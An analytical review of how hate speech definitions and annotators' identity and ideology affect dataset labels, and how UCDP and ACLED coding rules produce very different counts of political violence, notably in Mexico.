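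*Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (Korre, Muti and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of Levantine Arabic tweets whose definition of hate speech fits local law badly. The definition comes from an encyclopedia of the American constitution and covers gender and sexual orientation, which the Syrian, Jordanian and Israeli laws in the comparison do not. The American definition may well be better than all three laws, but somebody would have to argue for that.

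Some definitions of hate speech are much broader than others. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reprints one that includes hatred of people for their political opinions or social status. Under that definition, the tweet about Democrats terrorising old folks could count as hate speech. Definitions still vary. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) tests moderation models on several datasets and gives a separate definition for each.

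Wang, Caines and Hutchings doubt that a complete definition exists, and want teams to document the value judgements behind the one they choose. They also suggest that each definition can be valid in its own context. Cercas Curry and colleagues could hardly accept that without limits, because a codebook that left out Roma people would then be valid as long as its authors documented their reasons for the omission.

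### "White men are trash"

In *DefVerify*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) use this sentence to show how much can depend on one clause. They compared the definitions behind six English datasets. Two count dominant groups as possible targets of hate speech, two exclude them, and two don't address the question, so the annotators have to decide.

If a definition protects every group equally, the sentence is hate speech, because it calls people worthless for their race and sex. HateXplain's list of target groups includes men and white people. Meta's *Hateful conduct*, the policy for Facebook and Instagram, also bans calling people worthless because of their race or sex.

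If a definition covers only historically disadvantaged groups, the sentence may be offensive but isn't hate speech. The definition used for the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset, one of the six, excludes men, white people and heterosexuals. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) quotes a similar scholarly definition, which requires an intention to promote hatred against "traditionally disadvantaged groups".

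"Black women are trash" is hate speech under both definitions, but the same insult to white men is hate speech only under equal protection. A supporter of equal protection would say that the limited definition is obviously unfair, because only the target has changed. Supporters of the limited definition think the two insults have different effects, because an insult to Black women adds to a long history of exclusion and an insult to white men usually doesn't.

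The limited definition also requires someone to decide which groups are disadvantaged, and the answer varies from place to place. Christians are a large majority in Mexico and a vulnerable minority in Pakistan. An equal definition avoids this decision, but it prevents annotators from considering history even where it is clear.

It isn't clear which definition Cercas Curry and colleagues would choose. They complain that subjective labelling ignores existing marginalisation, which suggests the limited one. But they also quote a United Nations definition that covers pejorative language about anyone "on the basis of who they are", and "white men are trash" plainly fits it.

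In practice, companies mix the two. Meta protects all races and both sexes, but it defines slurs partly by their links to historical oppression. Enforcement can differ from the written rule. Business Report's *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* describes how engineers lowered the priority of contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans. Facebook still classed these comments as hate speech, but its software stopped deleting them automatically and so deleted about 10,000 fewer comments a day.

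### Who may set the standard

A legislature has a mandate that a research team lacks, and courts give reasons and hear appeals. But legal definitions differ between countries. *Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023) compared eleven definitions from laws and platform policies, and found that they describe the forbidden conduct in similar terms but differ in the groups they protect. Governments can also write laws that shield their own supporters. This danger is greater in wartime, when the state that writes the terrorism law is also a party to the fighting.

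Platform policies are detailed and public, and moderators have to enforce them, so they are the natural standard for a classifier that will work on that platform, but a company can change its policy for reasons unrelated to the posts. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had begun to allow allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. A post calling gay people mentally ill broke Meta's rules in December 2024 and complied with them a month later. In June 2020, Reddit's rule on hate did not protect groups "in the majority". Gigafact's *Did Reddit revise its hate speech policies* (2020) found that Reddit had removed this wording by 7 July, after right-wing sites publicised it, and that Reddit said it had acted on feedback. Anyone who believes that such labels can be right or wrong has to look beyond the policy to decide which version was better.

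Human rights standards depend less on any one company or government, but they don't all set the same threshold. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The Future of Free Speech (2023), a group that campaigns for free expression, notes that Facebook's first rules set a much lower threshold. The United Nations definition that Cercas Curry and colleagues use also sets a much lower one. *Down the Rabbit Hole* (Govers et al., 2023) presents that definition as the international consensus. "White men are trash" meets it but would almost certainly not count as incitement under the covenant. A team that adopts "human rights standards" therefore still has to make most of the decision about where to set the threshold.

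Members of the groups under attack bear the harm and often recognise insults that others miss, so there is good reason to consult them. But they may disagree with each other. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators labelled posts containing slurs that their own communities have reclaimed. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. These figures are rough because each slur had fewer than ten annotators, who received no training. Reclaimed slurs are an especially hard case, and the same people might agree much more about insults from hostile outsiders. Still, a team that wants a community to set its standard has to decide what to do when its members disagree.

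It could ask the general public instead. According to Axios' *Facebook sidelined hate speech study* (2021), Facebook's researchers asked thousands of users to rank abusive posts, and even white conservatives rated those aimed at minorities as the most harmful. This suggests that a public standard need not ignore minorities. Such a standard would also be harder for either party to dismiss. But Facebook's users are not a representative public, and ranking posts by harm doesn't show how harmful a post must be to count as hate speech. A representative survey also wouldn't help Roma people in a country where most respondents look down on them.

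None of these authorities is right for every purpose. A researcher measuring illegal speech in Jordan should use Jordanian law even if she thinks it is too narrow, but she shouldn't claim to have measured all hate speech in Jordan.

### Excluding some judgements, and whose politics decides

Perspectivists can reply that keeping disagreement doesn't require keeping every label. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, say that annotators might reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". They want teams to set the limits of acceptable disagreement openly and document their reasons for discarding data. A team could decide in advance that calling an ethnic group born thieves is hateful, and discard "not hateful" labels for posts that do so. It could still keep the full range of labels for a post arguing for fewer visas.

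Fleisig and colleagues also describe a range of practices from "democratic" to "expert-driven". Medical labels require people with medical training, while a community setting its own norms should hear from all its members. This reply answers much of the complaint about counting prejudiced views. Zeerak Talat is an author of both papers. But Fleisig and colleagues accept that some labels are wrong whoever gives them. Researchers still disagree about how many posts have only one acceptable label, and perspectivists who set limits also have to say who may set them.

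Critics of speech regulation worry that whoever decides which labels are correct will write their own politics into them. Cercas Curry and colleagues give the idea that women are naturally more nurturing as an example of sexism that passes for science. Many conservative and religious people believe it, and some would defend it as biology. If a codebook labels it hateful, one side of an ongoing argument becomes the correct answer, and a classifier trained on those labels will learn to flag the other side. By contrast, Meta's policy expressly allows people to argue for keeping women out of military jobs.

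The same worry exists on the left. In *How Hate Frames Target Marginalized Communities and Police Dissent*, Khan (2026) argues that platforms use rules against hate to target Muslims and Palestinians. Khan objects that Meta treats "Zionist" as a stand-in for "Jewish", so it would remove "Zionism should be eradicated" but might allow "Islam should be eradicated" as an attack on an idea. A defender of the rule would answer that some people write "Zionist" when they mean "Jew" to escape moderation. Whoever writes the codebook has to decide when the word refers to a political movement and when it refers to a people, and one side or the other will see the decision as partisan.

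Cercas Curry and colleagues partly anticipate this criticism by separating the label from the decision to remove a post. A researcher can record that a post is sexist without saying that anyone should delete it. That distinction disappears if a platform uses the labels to train its moderation software. A better answer is that leaving the standard unstated doesn't keep politics out of the labels. Röttger and colleagues point out that outsiders can at least challenge a written rule. Critics can accept this and still ask for a narrow standard, limited to threats and incitement, which people of different parties could more easily agree on. It would interfere less with political argument, but it would leave the post about Roma people unlabelled.

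Dataset makers can leave part of the choice to whoever uses the data. Khurana and colleagues marked test sentences for whether they target a dominant group, contain a slur or incite violence, so that researchers can adjust the labels to fit different definitions. Annotators could record the same features in ordinary datasets. The makers would then not have to decide whether white men can be targets of hate speech, but a platform that used the dataset to remove posts would have to.

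## How much identity and ideology change hate speech labels

Even after a team has settled on a definition and written its codebook, replacing a Democratic annotator with a Republican, or a white annotator with a Black one, would probably change some labels. Researchers have tried for about ten years to measure how many. Most have found differences between groups, but the differences are usually small, and some are in a direction few people would expect.

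### Conservatives and liberals on election posts

Among the 34 Americans who labelled 2024 election posts for Wang and colleagues, those further to the right called more posts hate speech. Wang and colleagues report a Cramér's V of 0.17 between ideology and this label, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). For a yes-or-no label, squaring V gives the share of the variation in labels that the grouping accounts for, so ideology accounted for about 3 per cent. The paper's chi-square statistic implies a slightly higher V, about 0.19. For the label "speculation", meaning unverified claims that serve a political purpose, V was 0.27, so ideology accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation.

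Centrists used the speculation label most, and its correlation with annotators' position on the liberal–conservative scale was only −0.07, so the speculation figure doesn't reflect a simple divide between left and right.

Many people would expect conservatives to use the label "hate speech" less than liberals do. One possible explanation for a different result is that the definition also covers damaging falsehoods about a person, and conservatives may have been quicker to flag attacks on Donald Trump. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

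Even 0.17 may be too high. Only six of the annotators were conservative and three were Republicans. Each annotator labelled about 88 posts, and the significance test treats the resulting 3,000 or so labels as if they came from 3,000 different people. If ideology had no effect, but a tenth of the variation in labels came from some annotators being generally more inclined than others to label posts as hate speech, V would still be around 0.1 because of who happened to be in which group. Education and area of residence, which few people would expect to matter much, produced values between 0.07 and 0.15 on the labels where they were significant.

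### Race in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus

Ostrowicki and Plisiecki used 44,813 ratings of comments aimed at people of colour, from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, to test whether white annotators and annotators of colour responded to the same wording. They turned each comment into 62 numbers that roughly capture its meaning, then predicted hate speech scores from those numbers, letting the prediction rule differ by the annotator's race.

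The full model explained 66 per cent of the variation in scores. Letting the rule differ by race explained 1.9 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variation, which is less than 1 per cent of the total. White annotators also gave slightly higher scores on average, but this difference explains less than 0.1 per cent of the variation.

So the two groups mostly shared a standard. Where they differed, white annotators seemed to respond more to explicit attacks and comparisons with disease, and annotators of colour to remarks whose meaning depends on context. This pattern is shaky, because it changed a good deal when the researchers repeated the analysis with a different way of turning words into numbers. They also treated every rating as independent, as Wang and colleagues did.

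*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) avoided this problem by giving every annotator and every comment a separate baseline, so that a few strict individuals can't make their whole group look strict. In 17,693 ratings by 1,385 annotators from the same corpus, no annotator trait, including race, gender and ideology, had a clear effect by itself. The same was true of 13,036 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were, although an earlier analysis of those ratings, without a baseline for each annotator, had reported demographic differences.

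This is good evidence against a large general effect of race or gender in these two datasets, but weaker evidence against a small one, because the method is designed to push small and uncertain effects towards zero.

Some combinations of traits did have a clear effect. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. These differences largely cancel out, so comparing old and young annotators without considering their politics would have missed them.

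Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, are more confident that race and gender matter. They took comments whose ratings formed separate clusters and compared how divided raters were within each demographic group and within random groups of the same size. Race had a statistically significant link with these splits in three of four datasets, and gender did in two.

But the scores are hard to interpret. African American annotators had a score of −0.04 in one set of chatbot conversations and +0.09 in a similar set. The researchers also interpret a positive score as a group's disagreement with everybody else, but by their formula it means that the group is unusually divided internally. A more useful result may be that some splits remained however they divided the annotators in the two datasets with about five annotators per comment. They suggest that about 20 annotators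 per comment would be enough to attribute such splits reliably.

### Attitudes and labels for sexism

Demographic groups contain people with very different beliefs, so some researchers measure annotators' beliefs directly. For *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024), 43 British crowd workers relabelled posts from two datasets of online sexism, with up to 23 labels per post. They also answered questionnaires on three attitudes: right-wing authoritarianism (attachment to tradition and conformity), social dominance orientation (approval of hierarchies between groups) and hostile neosexism (denial that women still face discrimination and opposition to measures to help them).

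Workers with high authoritarianism scores were more likely than those with moderate scores to call a post sexist, while those with high scores for dominance or neosexism were less likely. Someone who would otherwise have a 50 per cent chance of calling a post sexist would have an estimated 93 per cent chance with high authoritarianism, 15 per cent with high dominance and 18 per cent with high neosexism.

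With so few workers, the estimates are very imprecise. For high authoritarianism, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 67 to 99 per cent. Workers with *very* high authoritarianism did not differ significantly from the moderate group, which is odd if the attitude drives the labels. Men called more posts sexist than women did, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

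An earlier pilot by the same research group, *Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence* (Abercrombie, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024), found no significant effect of attitudes. In the pilot, 41 British workers relabelled 400 posts. The share of posts that a worker called sexist correlated at 0.08 with authoritarianism and 0.42 with social dominance, neither of them significant. The social dominance result was in the opposite direction from that of the later study. Gender and right-wing politics did not correlate significantly with the labels either.

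White workers called more posts sexist (a correlation of 0.51, p = 0.02). But this was one of five demographic comparisons, and a standard correction for five tests would raise the p-value to 0.10.

The pilot's null results deserve as much caution as its positive ones. Judging from the p-values, most of the demographic comparisons apparently included only about 20 of the 41 workers, and the attitude comparisons only about 14. With 14 people, a correlation has to exceed 0.53 to be statistically significant, so the pilot can't rule out a strong link between attitudes and labels.

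In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues used a larger sample of 109 American workers, each of whom labelled 30 tweets sent to women in public life. As with the election posts, people on the right flagged more. In the first phase, workers answered a yes-or-no question, and those who leaned right called 41.5 per cent of tweets hate speech, compared with 28.9 per cent for those who leaned left. In the second phase, workers chose between "not hate speech" and five specific kinds of hate speech, and the figures rose to 68.1 and 45.4 per cent.

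The gap widened when workers used more specific categories, though defenders of procedure might have expected it to narrow. This isn't a clean test, because the phase with those categories always came second and one of the five was a catch-all for anything else the worker thought hateful. The gap between men and women shrank. Women flagged 42.4 per cent of tweets in the first phase and men 31.4 per cent, but the difference in the second phase was not significant.

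In the first phase of Hettiachchi and colleagues' study, left-leaning workers agreed with the researchers' own labels 70 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for right-leaning workers. The researchers call this agreement "accuracy", although they accept that expert labels aren't the same as ground truth.

Benevolent sexism, the belief that women are delicate and need men's protection, may explain why people with traditional views flag more sexism. An obscene insult to a woman may especially shock someone who holds this belief. In Hettiachchi and colleagues' data, the correlation between benevolent sexism and the share of tweets flagged was 0.34 in the first phase and 0.50 in the second. Jiang and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their authoritarian workers.

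### The studies that started this research

According to *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Zeerak Waseem found in 2016 that amateur annotators labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even though both had received training. In 2019 *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, by Maarten Sap and colleagues, reported that software wrongly flagged tweets in African American English as toxic. White annotators may have contributed to this by misjudging the dialect.

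Savannah Larimore and colleagues compared white and non-white annotators in 2021. According to Maurer and colleagues, the differences between the two groups depended on whether a post contained, for example, the n-word or a reference to police brutality.

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), the most informative of the early studies, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts. Five were prejudiced against Black people without using slurs ("I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference"), five were in African American English, and five contained ordinary swearing. The annotators then answered questions about their beliefs.

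On the five anti-Black posts, annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs gave lower ratings for racism, with a correlation of −0.57. The correlation between conservatism and racism ratings was −0.44. Women rated the posts as more racist than men did, by about a third of a standard deviation. Black and white annotators didn't differ significantly on racism, and differed only slightly on offensiveness, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5.

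The pattern reversed for posts in African American English, which conservatives and people with racist beliefs were more likely to find toxic. Someone who averaged all the ratings could easily conclude that conservatives and liberals had similar standards, even though they disagreed about which posts were toxic.

Sap and colleagues then ran a second study that imitated ordinary dataset labelling, in which 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Annotators with more racist beliefs still tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist, but the coefficient was only −0.19, and the paper lists no significant association with politics, gender or race for those posts. The two studies used different statistical models, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. The second study also measured each attitude with a single question, which would weaken any measured association.

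*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared how three pools of American raters, grouped by self-described identity, labelled the same comments. Rater identity made a statistically significant difference to labels for attacks on identity. For example, LGBTQ raters tended to find homophobic comments more toxic than other raters did.

### From group averages to individual annotators

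A difference between two groups can be real and still reveal very little about any one member. Suppose that two equally large groups rate a post for hatefulness, that their averages differ by 0.3 points, and that ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1.2. The standardised gap is:

0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25

Each group's average is 0.15 points from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.15² = 0.0225. The variance within groups is 1.2² = 1.44. Group membership therefore explains this share of the total:

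0.0225 / (0.0225 + 1.44) = 1.5 per cent

With a thousand people in each group, this gap is too large to reasonably put down to chance. But a random person from the stricter group would be stricter than a random person from the other group only 57 per cent of the time. If we had to guess which group a single rating came from, we would be right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by tossing a coin.

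The ecological fallacy is treating a group average as a fact about each member. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographics help to predict individual labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators and a network with a separate output for each annotator, like the one Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues built. They added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they trained versions with annotators shuffled between groups at random.

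The real groups were no better than random ones. For example, the average F1 for men was 68.0 without a group layer, 67.7 with the real gender groups and 67.6 with random groups. For women, it was 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4, respectively.

That experiment tests whether demographics add anything once a model has learned from a person's labels. Those labels already reflect any influence of her upbringing or politics on her judgement, so it is not surprising that her age and gender add little. A fairer test of demographics uses annotators the model has never seen.

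Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran both tests in *Beyond Demographics*. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, on 147,297 labels for offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. Some versions of the model received only the text, some also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, and others received an identity number that let the model link each person's labels.

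For annotators who appeared in the training data, demographics improved the model's predictions slightly and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers did not help further. For new annotators, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

The researchers also worked out why demographics had seemed to help. The improvement came mostly from annotators with a unique combination of traits. If a dataset contains only one Black man over 60 with a college degree, that description identifies him as well as his name would. For annotators with common profiles, such as white women in their fifties with college degrees, adding the profile barely improved the model.

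So an annotator's earlier labels predict her next one far better than her demographics do. Identity may still influence labels, because none of the five tasks focused on attacks against the annotators' own groups. Orlikowski and colleagues also mention a 2023 experiment by Eve Fleisig and others in which demographics improved predictions and annotator ID numbers made them worse, so the result may not hold for every dataset or model.

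### Who was recruited, what they read and what they were asked

All these estimates depend on who signs up to annotate. Sap and colleagues tried to recruit a politically diverse group, but 59 per cent of their 641 annotators were liberal and 29 per cent conservative. Conservatives who label abusive posts for small payments may also differ from other conservatives.

Results can differ even between two samples from the same pool of annotators. Maurer and colleagues randomly split 4,309 annotators from an international dataset into two halves with similar demographics and analysed each separately. Only about half of the clear effects appeared in both.

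The way a project assigns posts to annotators can make groups appear to differ when they don't. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, Hindu annotators seemed to respond unusually to comments with slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters. Maurer and colleagues found that more Hindu annotators than usual had happened to receive such comments and had tended to rate them as not hateful, so the apparent effect of religion was due to chance in how comments were assigned. Sap and colleagues avoided this problem in their first study by giving every annotator the same 15 posts, but the results may apply only to those posts.

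Attitude questions can also be so similar to the labelling task that a strong correlation between answers and labels means little. In one large dataset, Maurer and colleagues found that the only annotator characteristics with a clear effect in every sample were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Both questions ask for nearly the same judgement as the toxicity rating. A milder version of this problem affects Sap and colleagues' correlation of 0.53 between racism ratings and the belief that hate speech does harm. Their annotators answered the attitude questions after rating the posts, so some may have adjusted their answers to look consistent.

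Annotators' opinions probably differ more than their labels show, because some set their own views aside to make sure they get paid. Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed nine crowd workers, several of whom said they put the instructions ahead of their own opinions because clients can refuse to pay. One said that "being subjective is a big no-no for me". Another, with a long record on the platform, felt free to use his own judgement. Sap and colleagues asked for personal opinions and gave no definition of toxicity, so differences should be smaller in a project with strict rules than in their study.

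### Where the differences are largest

Putting the results on one scale makes them easier to compare. The shares below are worked out from the effect sizes in each paper.

| Source | Grouping and posts | What varies | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrowicki and Plisiecki | Race; comments aimed at people of colour | Single ratings | Under 1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Ideology; election posts | Single labels | 3% |
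| Sap and colleagues | Gender; anti-Black posts | Each person's average over five posts | 3% |
| Hettiachchi and colleagues | Left or right; tweets to women (first phase) | Each person's share of 15 tweets flagged | 10% |
| Sap and colleagues | Conservatism; anti-Black posts | Each person's average over five posts | 19% |
| Sap and colleagues | Racist beliefs; anti-Black posts | Each person's average over five posts | 33% |

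The figures at the bottom of the table look far more alarming than those at the top, partly because of how they are calculated. A single label depends heavily on the post and on passing conditions such as fatigue, and averaging a person's ratings over several posts removes much of this variation. Suppose that ideology explains 3 per cent of the variation in single labels, and that all stable differences between annotators explain 10 per cent. If these same annotators each rated enough of the same posts, only the stable differences would remain in their averages, and ideology would explain 30 per cent of the variation in those averages.

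The rest of the contrast seems to be real. Beliefs about the subject of a post predict labels better than demographic categories do, at least for racism, where the samples are reasonably large. Demographics matter most when the post concerns the annotator's own group, as with Goyal and colleagues' LGBTQ raters. In the international dataset, women apparently gave higher toxicity ratings than men to comments with slurs about prostitution, although gender had no clear effect overall. But annotators with a close connection to the subject don't always rate differently. Munir and colleagues found that annotators recruited for relevant experience gave much the same harm ratings as others.

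Gender seems to matter less for extreme posts. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite an experiment in which 40 men and 40 women judged 400 German statements about women, and the two groups were most consistent about the most misogynistic ones.

A small overall difference can therefore hide a large one on a few posts. Suppose liberals and conservatives label 950 of a dataset's 1,000 posts identically. The other 50 are veiled remarks about Black people, and 70 per cent of liberals and 40 per cent of conservatives label each one hateful. Across the whole dataset the gap is only 1.5 percentage points, which a typical study would miss. But with majority voting, panels of five liberals would label about 42 of those 50 posts hateful, and panels of five conservatives about 16. Researchers would find this difference only by comparing annotators on that kind of post separately.

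## How definitions of political violence shape the count before annotators begin

An event dataset's rules can change its totals by thousands of deaths even if every coder applies the rules perfectly, whereas an annotator's politics may change the labels on a few dozen posts in a thousand. ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths in Mexico in 2021. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) recorded 28, according to three researchers who compared the two projects.

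### From a report to a row

The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) explains that UCDP's coders search news wires each month for words such as "kill", "wounded" and "massacre". They also read local media, reports by human rights groups and some social media. They then run extra searches on unclear events and on conflicts that are a few deaths short of the threshold for inclusion. This is sensible, but it means coders investigate a conflict with 23 known deaths more thoroughly than one with five.

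UCDP includes three kinds of violence. State-based conflict is fighting over government or territory in which at least one side is a state. Non-state conflict is fighting between organised groups, and one-sided violence is the killing of civilians by a government or a named group. An event needs at least one death, and the actors must have reached 25 deaths in some calendar year. Once they have, the dataset also includes their events from years with fewer deaths. A militia that killed 24 civilians a year for a decade would never be included.

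ACLED sets no minimum number of deaths for an event. It includes force used by a group with a political purpose or motivation, "or with distinct political effects". Because of that last phrase, it also counts a good deal of violence by people who have no interest in politics.

Coders for either project have to establish facts and make judgements at every step:

| Step | Mostly factual | Needs a judgement |
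|---|---|---|
| Source search | Whether anyone reported the killing | Which sources to read and trust |
| Inclusion | Whether anyone died | Whether the violence was political |
| Actors | Who fired | How much evidence is enough to name them, and who counts as the government |
| Event type | Which weapon they used | Whether they meant to hit civilians |
| Deaths | How many people died | Which of the dead were civilians |

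UCDP and ACLED make many of these judgements in advance, in their codebooks. For example, UCDP treats whoever controls the capital as the government, and ACLED reclassified the Taliban from rebels to state forces after they took Afghanistan. ACLED says the label "state forces" doesn't imply legitimacy. Coders therefore don't have to decide who deserves to rule, though supporters of the losing side may still object to the label.

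ACLED's rules can give different labels to a soldier and a gang member who die in the same way. ACLED may record an off-duty soldier as a civilian if gunmen shoot him at home, because he was unarmed and couldn't fight back. But *Gang Violence*, ACLED's guide to coding organised crime in Latin America and the Caribbean, treats gang members as armed at all times, even if a report describes them as off duty.

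Differences in how datasets treat intention cause similar problems. Suppose an air force bombs a town where some rebels are staying and kills 30 residents. Högbladh instructs coders to treat imprecise bombing as state-based violence unless the attackers clearly targeted civilians, so the 30 would count as civilian deaths but not as victims of one-sided violence. ACLED's coders record civilians as the target if the military target was vague and civilians were the main people hit. Someone who compared "attacks on civilians" in the two datasets would therefore find this bombing in only one.

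UCDP's rule doesn't single out any side, but it excludes more killings from the one-sided category when a force shells towns than when it shoots villagers at close range. UCDP also excludes extrajudicial killings in custody from that category, which probably makes whichever side holds more prisoners look better.

Even the number of deaths depends on rules, because reports differ. ACLED uses the lowest reported figure until it has a better one, and records "dozens" as 12 and "hundreds" as 100. UCDP publishes low, best and high estimates.

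### Two counts of Mexico's dead

Clionadh Raleigh, Roudabeh Kishi and Andrew Linke compared the figures of 6,739 and 28 in 2023, when they wrote about their own ACLED project and three other datasets. They attributed the gap to UCDP's definitions. Mexican cartels often kill through small gangs that don't identify themselves, and journalists who identify the killers risk their lives, so a dataset that requires a named perpetrator will leave out these victims.

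Magnus Öberg, UCDP's director, disputes the figure in *Measurement Sophistry* (2025), writing that the 28 are only the victims of one-sided violence. UCDP recorded almost 19,000 deaths in Mexico that year in total. It identified 110 of the dead as civilians and 262 as gang members, and listed the rest as "unknown". The 28 were all civilians, so the other 82 civilians must have died in fighting between armed groups.

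"Unknown" means that coders couldn't tell from the sources whether a victim was a bystander or a gang member. UCDP's data are therefore compatible with any number of civilian deaths from 110 to more than 18,000. ACLED's figure falls within that range, and would be right if a little over a third of UCDP's unknown victims were civilians.

Öberg concludes that ACLED claims to distinguish civilians from gang members far more often than UCDP does. The difference seems to come from the projects' rules. If a newspaper reports only that several gunmen shot an unarmed man outside his house, an ACLED coder would apparently record him as a civilian, while a UCDP coder working from the same report would enter "unknown". As a result, ACLED probably counts some gang members as civilians, and UCDP records the status of thousands of people as unknown.

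A second gap runs in the opposite direction. Raleigh and colleagues said that civilians made up 81 per cent of the deaths ACLED recorded in Mexico. Öberg calculates from this that ACLED recorded about 8,320 deaths in total, less than half of UCDP's count, even though ACLED defines political violence much more broadly.

Part of the reason may be how ACLED handles anonymous killings. ACLED's guide to coding Mexico (2023) has coders assume a single attacker when a report doesn't say how many there were and nothing else points to a gang or a political victim. They leave these killings out because each could be a personal quarrel. Reports that say only "man killed by an unknown person" must be common in a country where, the guide notes, journalists censor themselves for safety.

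Vision of Humanity, a peace research website, puts UCDP's count of deaths from non-state violence in Mexico in 2021 at 18,783, nearly all of the total. Öberg doesn't explain how coders could assign so many deaths to fights between particular groups when they could identify so few of the dead. RULAC's *Non-international Armed Conflicts in Mexico*, part of a project that classifies conflicts under the laws of war, describes how hard such attribution had become by 2022. RULAC therefore stopped classifying the cartel wars as armed conflicts, although the violence remained high.

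So Raleigh and colleagues were wrong to present 28 as UCDP's count of dead civilians. But their explanation partly accounts for the low number, because UCDP can't count a killing by unidentified gunmen as one-sided violence until somebody links it to a government or a named group.

### When a gang killing is political

Davies, Engström and colleagues (2024), in *Organized violence 1989–2023, and the prevalence of organized crime groups*, write for UCDP that crime groups typically want money and have no political goals. UCDP still counts deaths when these groups fight each other, for example over a smuggling route, because its definition of non-state conflict doesn't require a political aim. It leaves out deaths in fighting between the Mexican government and the cartels, even on the same route, because state-based conflict must be about government or territory.

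ACLED's researchers ask instead whether gangs threaten public order so seriously that their violence becomes political. They assessed 51 countries and territories in Latin America and the Caribbean on eight indicators, including the homicide rate, ties between gangs and politicians, and control of large cities. If a place meets at least five, coders include its gang violence in general. Twelve places qualified, including Mexico, which met all eight.

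The list includes Ecuador but not Peru. When an unnamed drug gang kills a shopkeeper in Ecuador, ACLED counts the death as political violence. If the gang kills him in Peru, coders leave the death out. They would include the murder of a mayor in either country, because attacks on political figures count everywhere.

ACLED can also add a country to the list later. According to its *Region-Specific Methodology*, it added Venezuela's gang violence on 9 January 2023. The change brought in 4,750 events going back to 2018. Data downloaded a month earlier would have shown much less violence in Venezuela over the same years. Researchers who treat ACLED's data as ground truth for a language model also adopt this rule about gangs.

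### A fixed definition or a flexible one

Raleigh and colleagues think the Mexican case is typical. They argue that armed groups keep changing, and that definitions designed for civil wars hide violence by militias, gangs and hired killers. The Philippines supports their argument better than Mexico does. ACLED recorded at least 901 civilian deaths there in 2020, and Raleigh and colleagues attribute most of the country's violence against civilians to the campaign by police and vigilantes against drug suspects. A dataset that leaves out much of this campaign would give an aid agency a poor idea of who was in danger.

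Öberg replies that UCDP never set out to measure all political violence. Someone who studies the causes of civil war needs a dataset of civil wars, and adding cartel murders would make those causes harder to find. He also defends fixed definitions, because nobody can tell whether violence has risen if the meaning of "violence" changed in the meantime. He accepts that a wider definition picked up events outside UCDP's scope in the Philippine case, but he doesn't see that as a fault in UCDP.

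Both arguments are sound, since aid agencies and historians of civil war use the data differently and can reasonably want different datasets. But some of the dispute is about facts that anyone can check. For instance, Raleigh and colleagues said UCDP had missed violence by Pokot militias in Kenya, but Öberg lists nine conflicts involving the Pokot between 1997 and 2020, with more than twice as many deaths as ACLED recorded.

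Both sides have a stake in the dispute because each is defending its own project. According to Öberg, the journal that published the comparison rejected his reply even though both reviewers recommended publishing it, so UCDP published it.

### Deaths that nobody reports

Coders can only record what somebody has reported. Öberg describes a trade-off between local and international sources. Local media report smaller events in more detail, but their audience is more likely to favour one side. International agencies are less partisan but miss more events.

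Raleigh and colleagues accuse UCDP of relying on international agencies and subscription databases. Öberg replies that UCDP's coders find events in more than a thousand sources a year, and that for Syria in 2017 they used all but one of the sources ACLED named. He in turn criticizes ACLED for also trying to record non-violent events such as troop movements. Two researchers compared ACLED's records of troop movements in Darfur with those of a peacekeeping mission there and found no matching events.

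In Mexico, ACLED recorded at least 52 attacks on journalists in 2019, mostly by criminal organisations. Its researchers draw on at least nine national media groups to reduce political bias, because the families who own much of the press often have close ties to politicians. That helps if one newspaper protects a governor, but not if every reporter in a town fears the same cartel.

Counts can also miss deaths when killers hide the bodies. UCDP recorded fewer deaths in Mexico in 2025, but warns that disappearances were rising and, in the state of Sinaloa, were about as numerous as recorded homicides.

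After the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, some of the warring parties admitted their losses, and UCDP raised its figure for 2021 by about 115,000 deaths, as Davies and colleagues report. Even better-trained coders could not have found those deaths in the original news reports.

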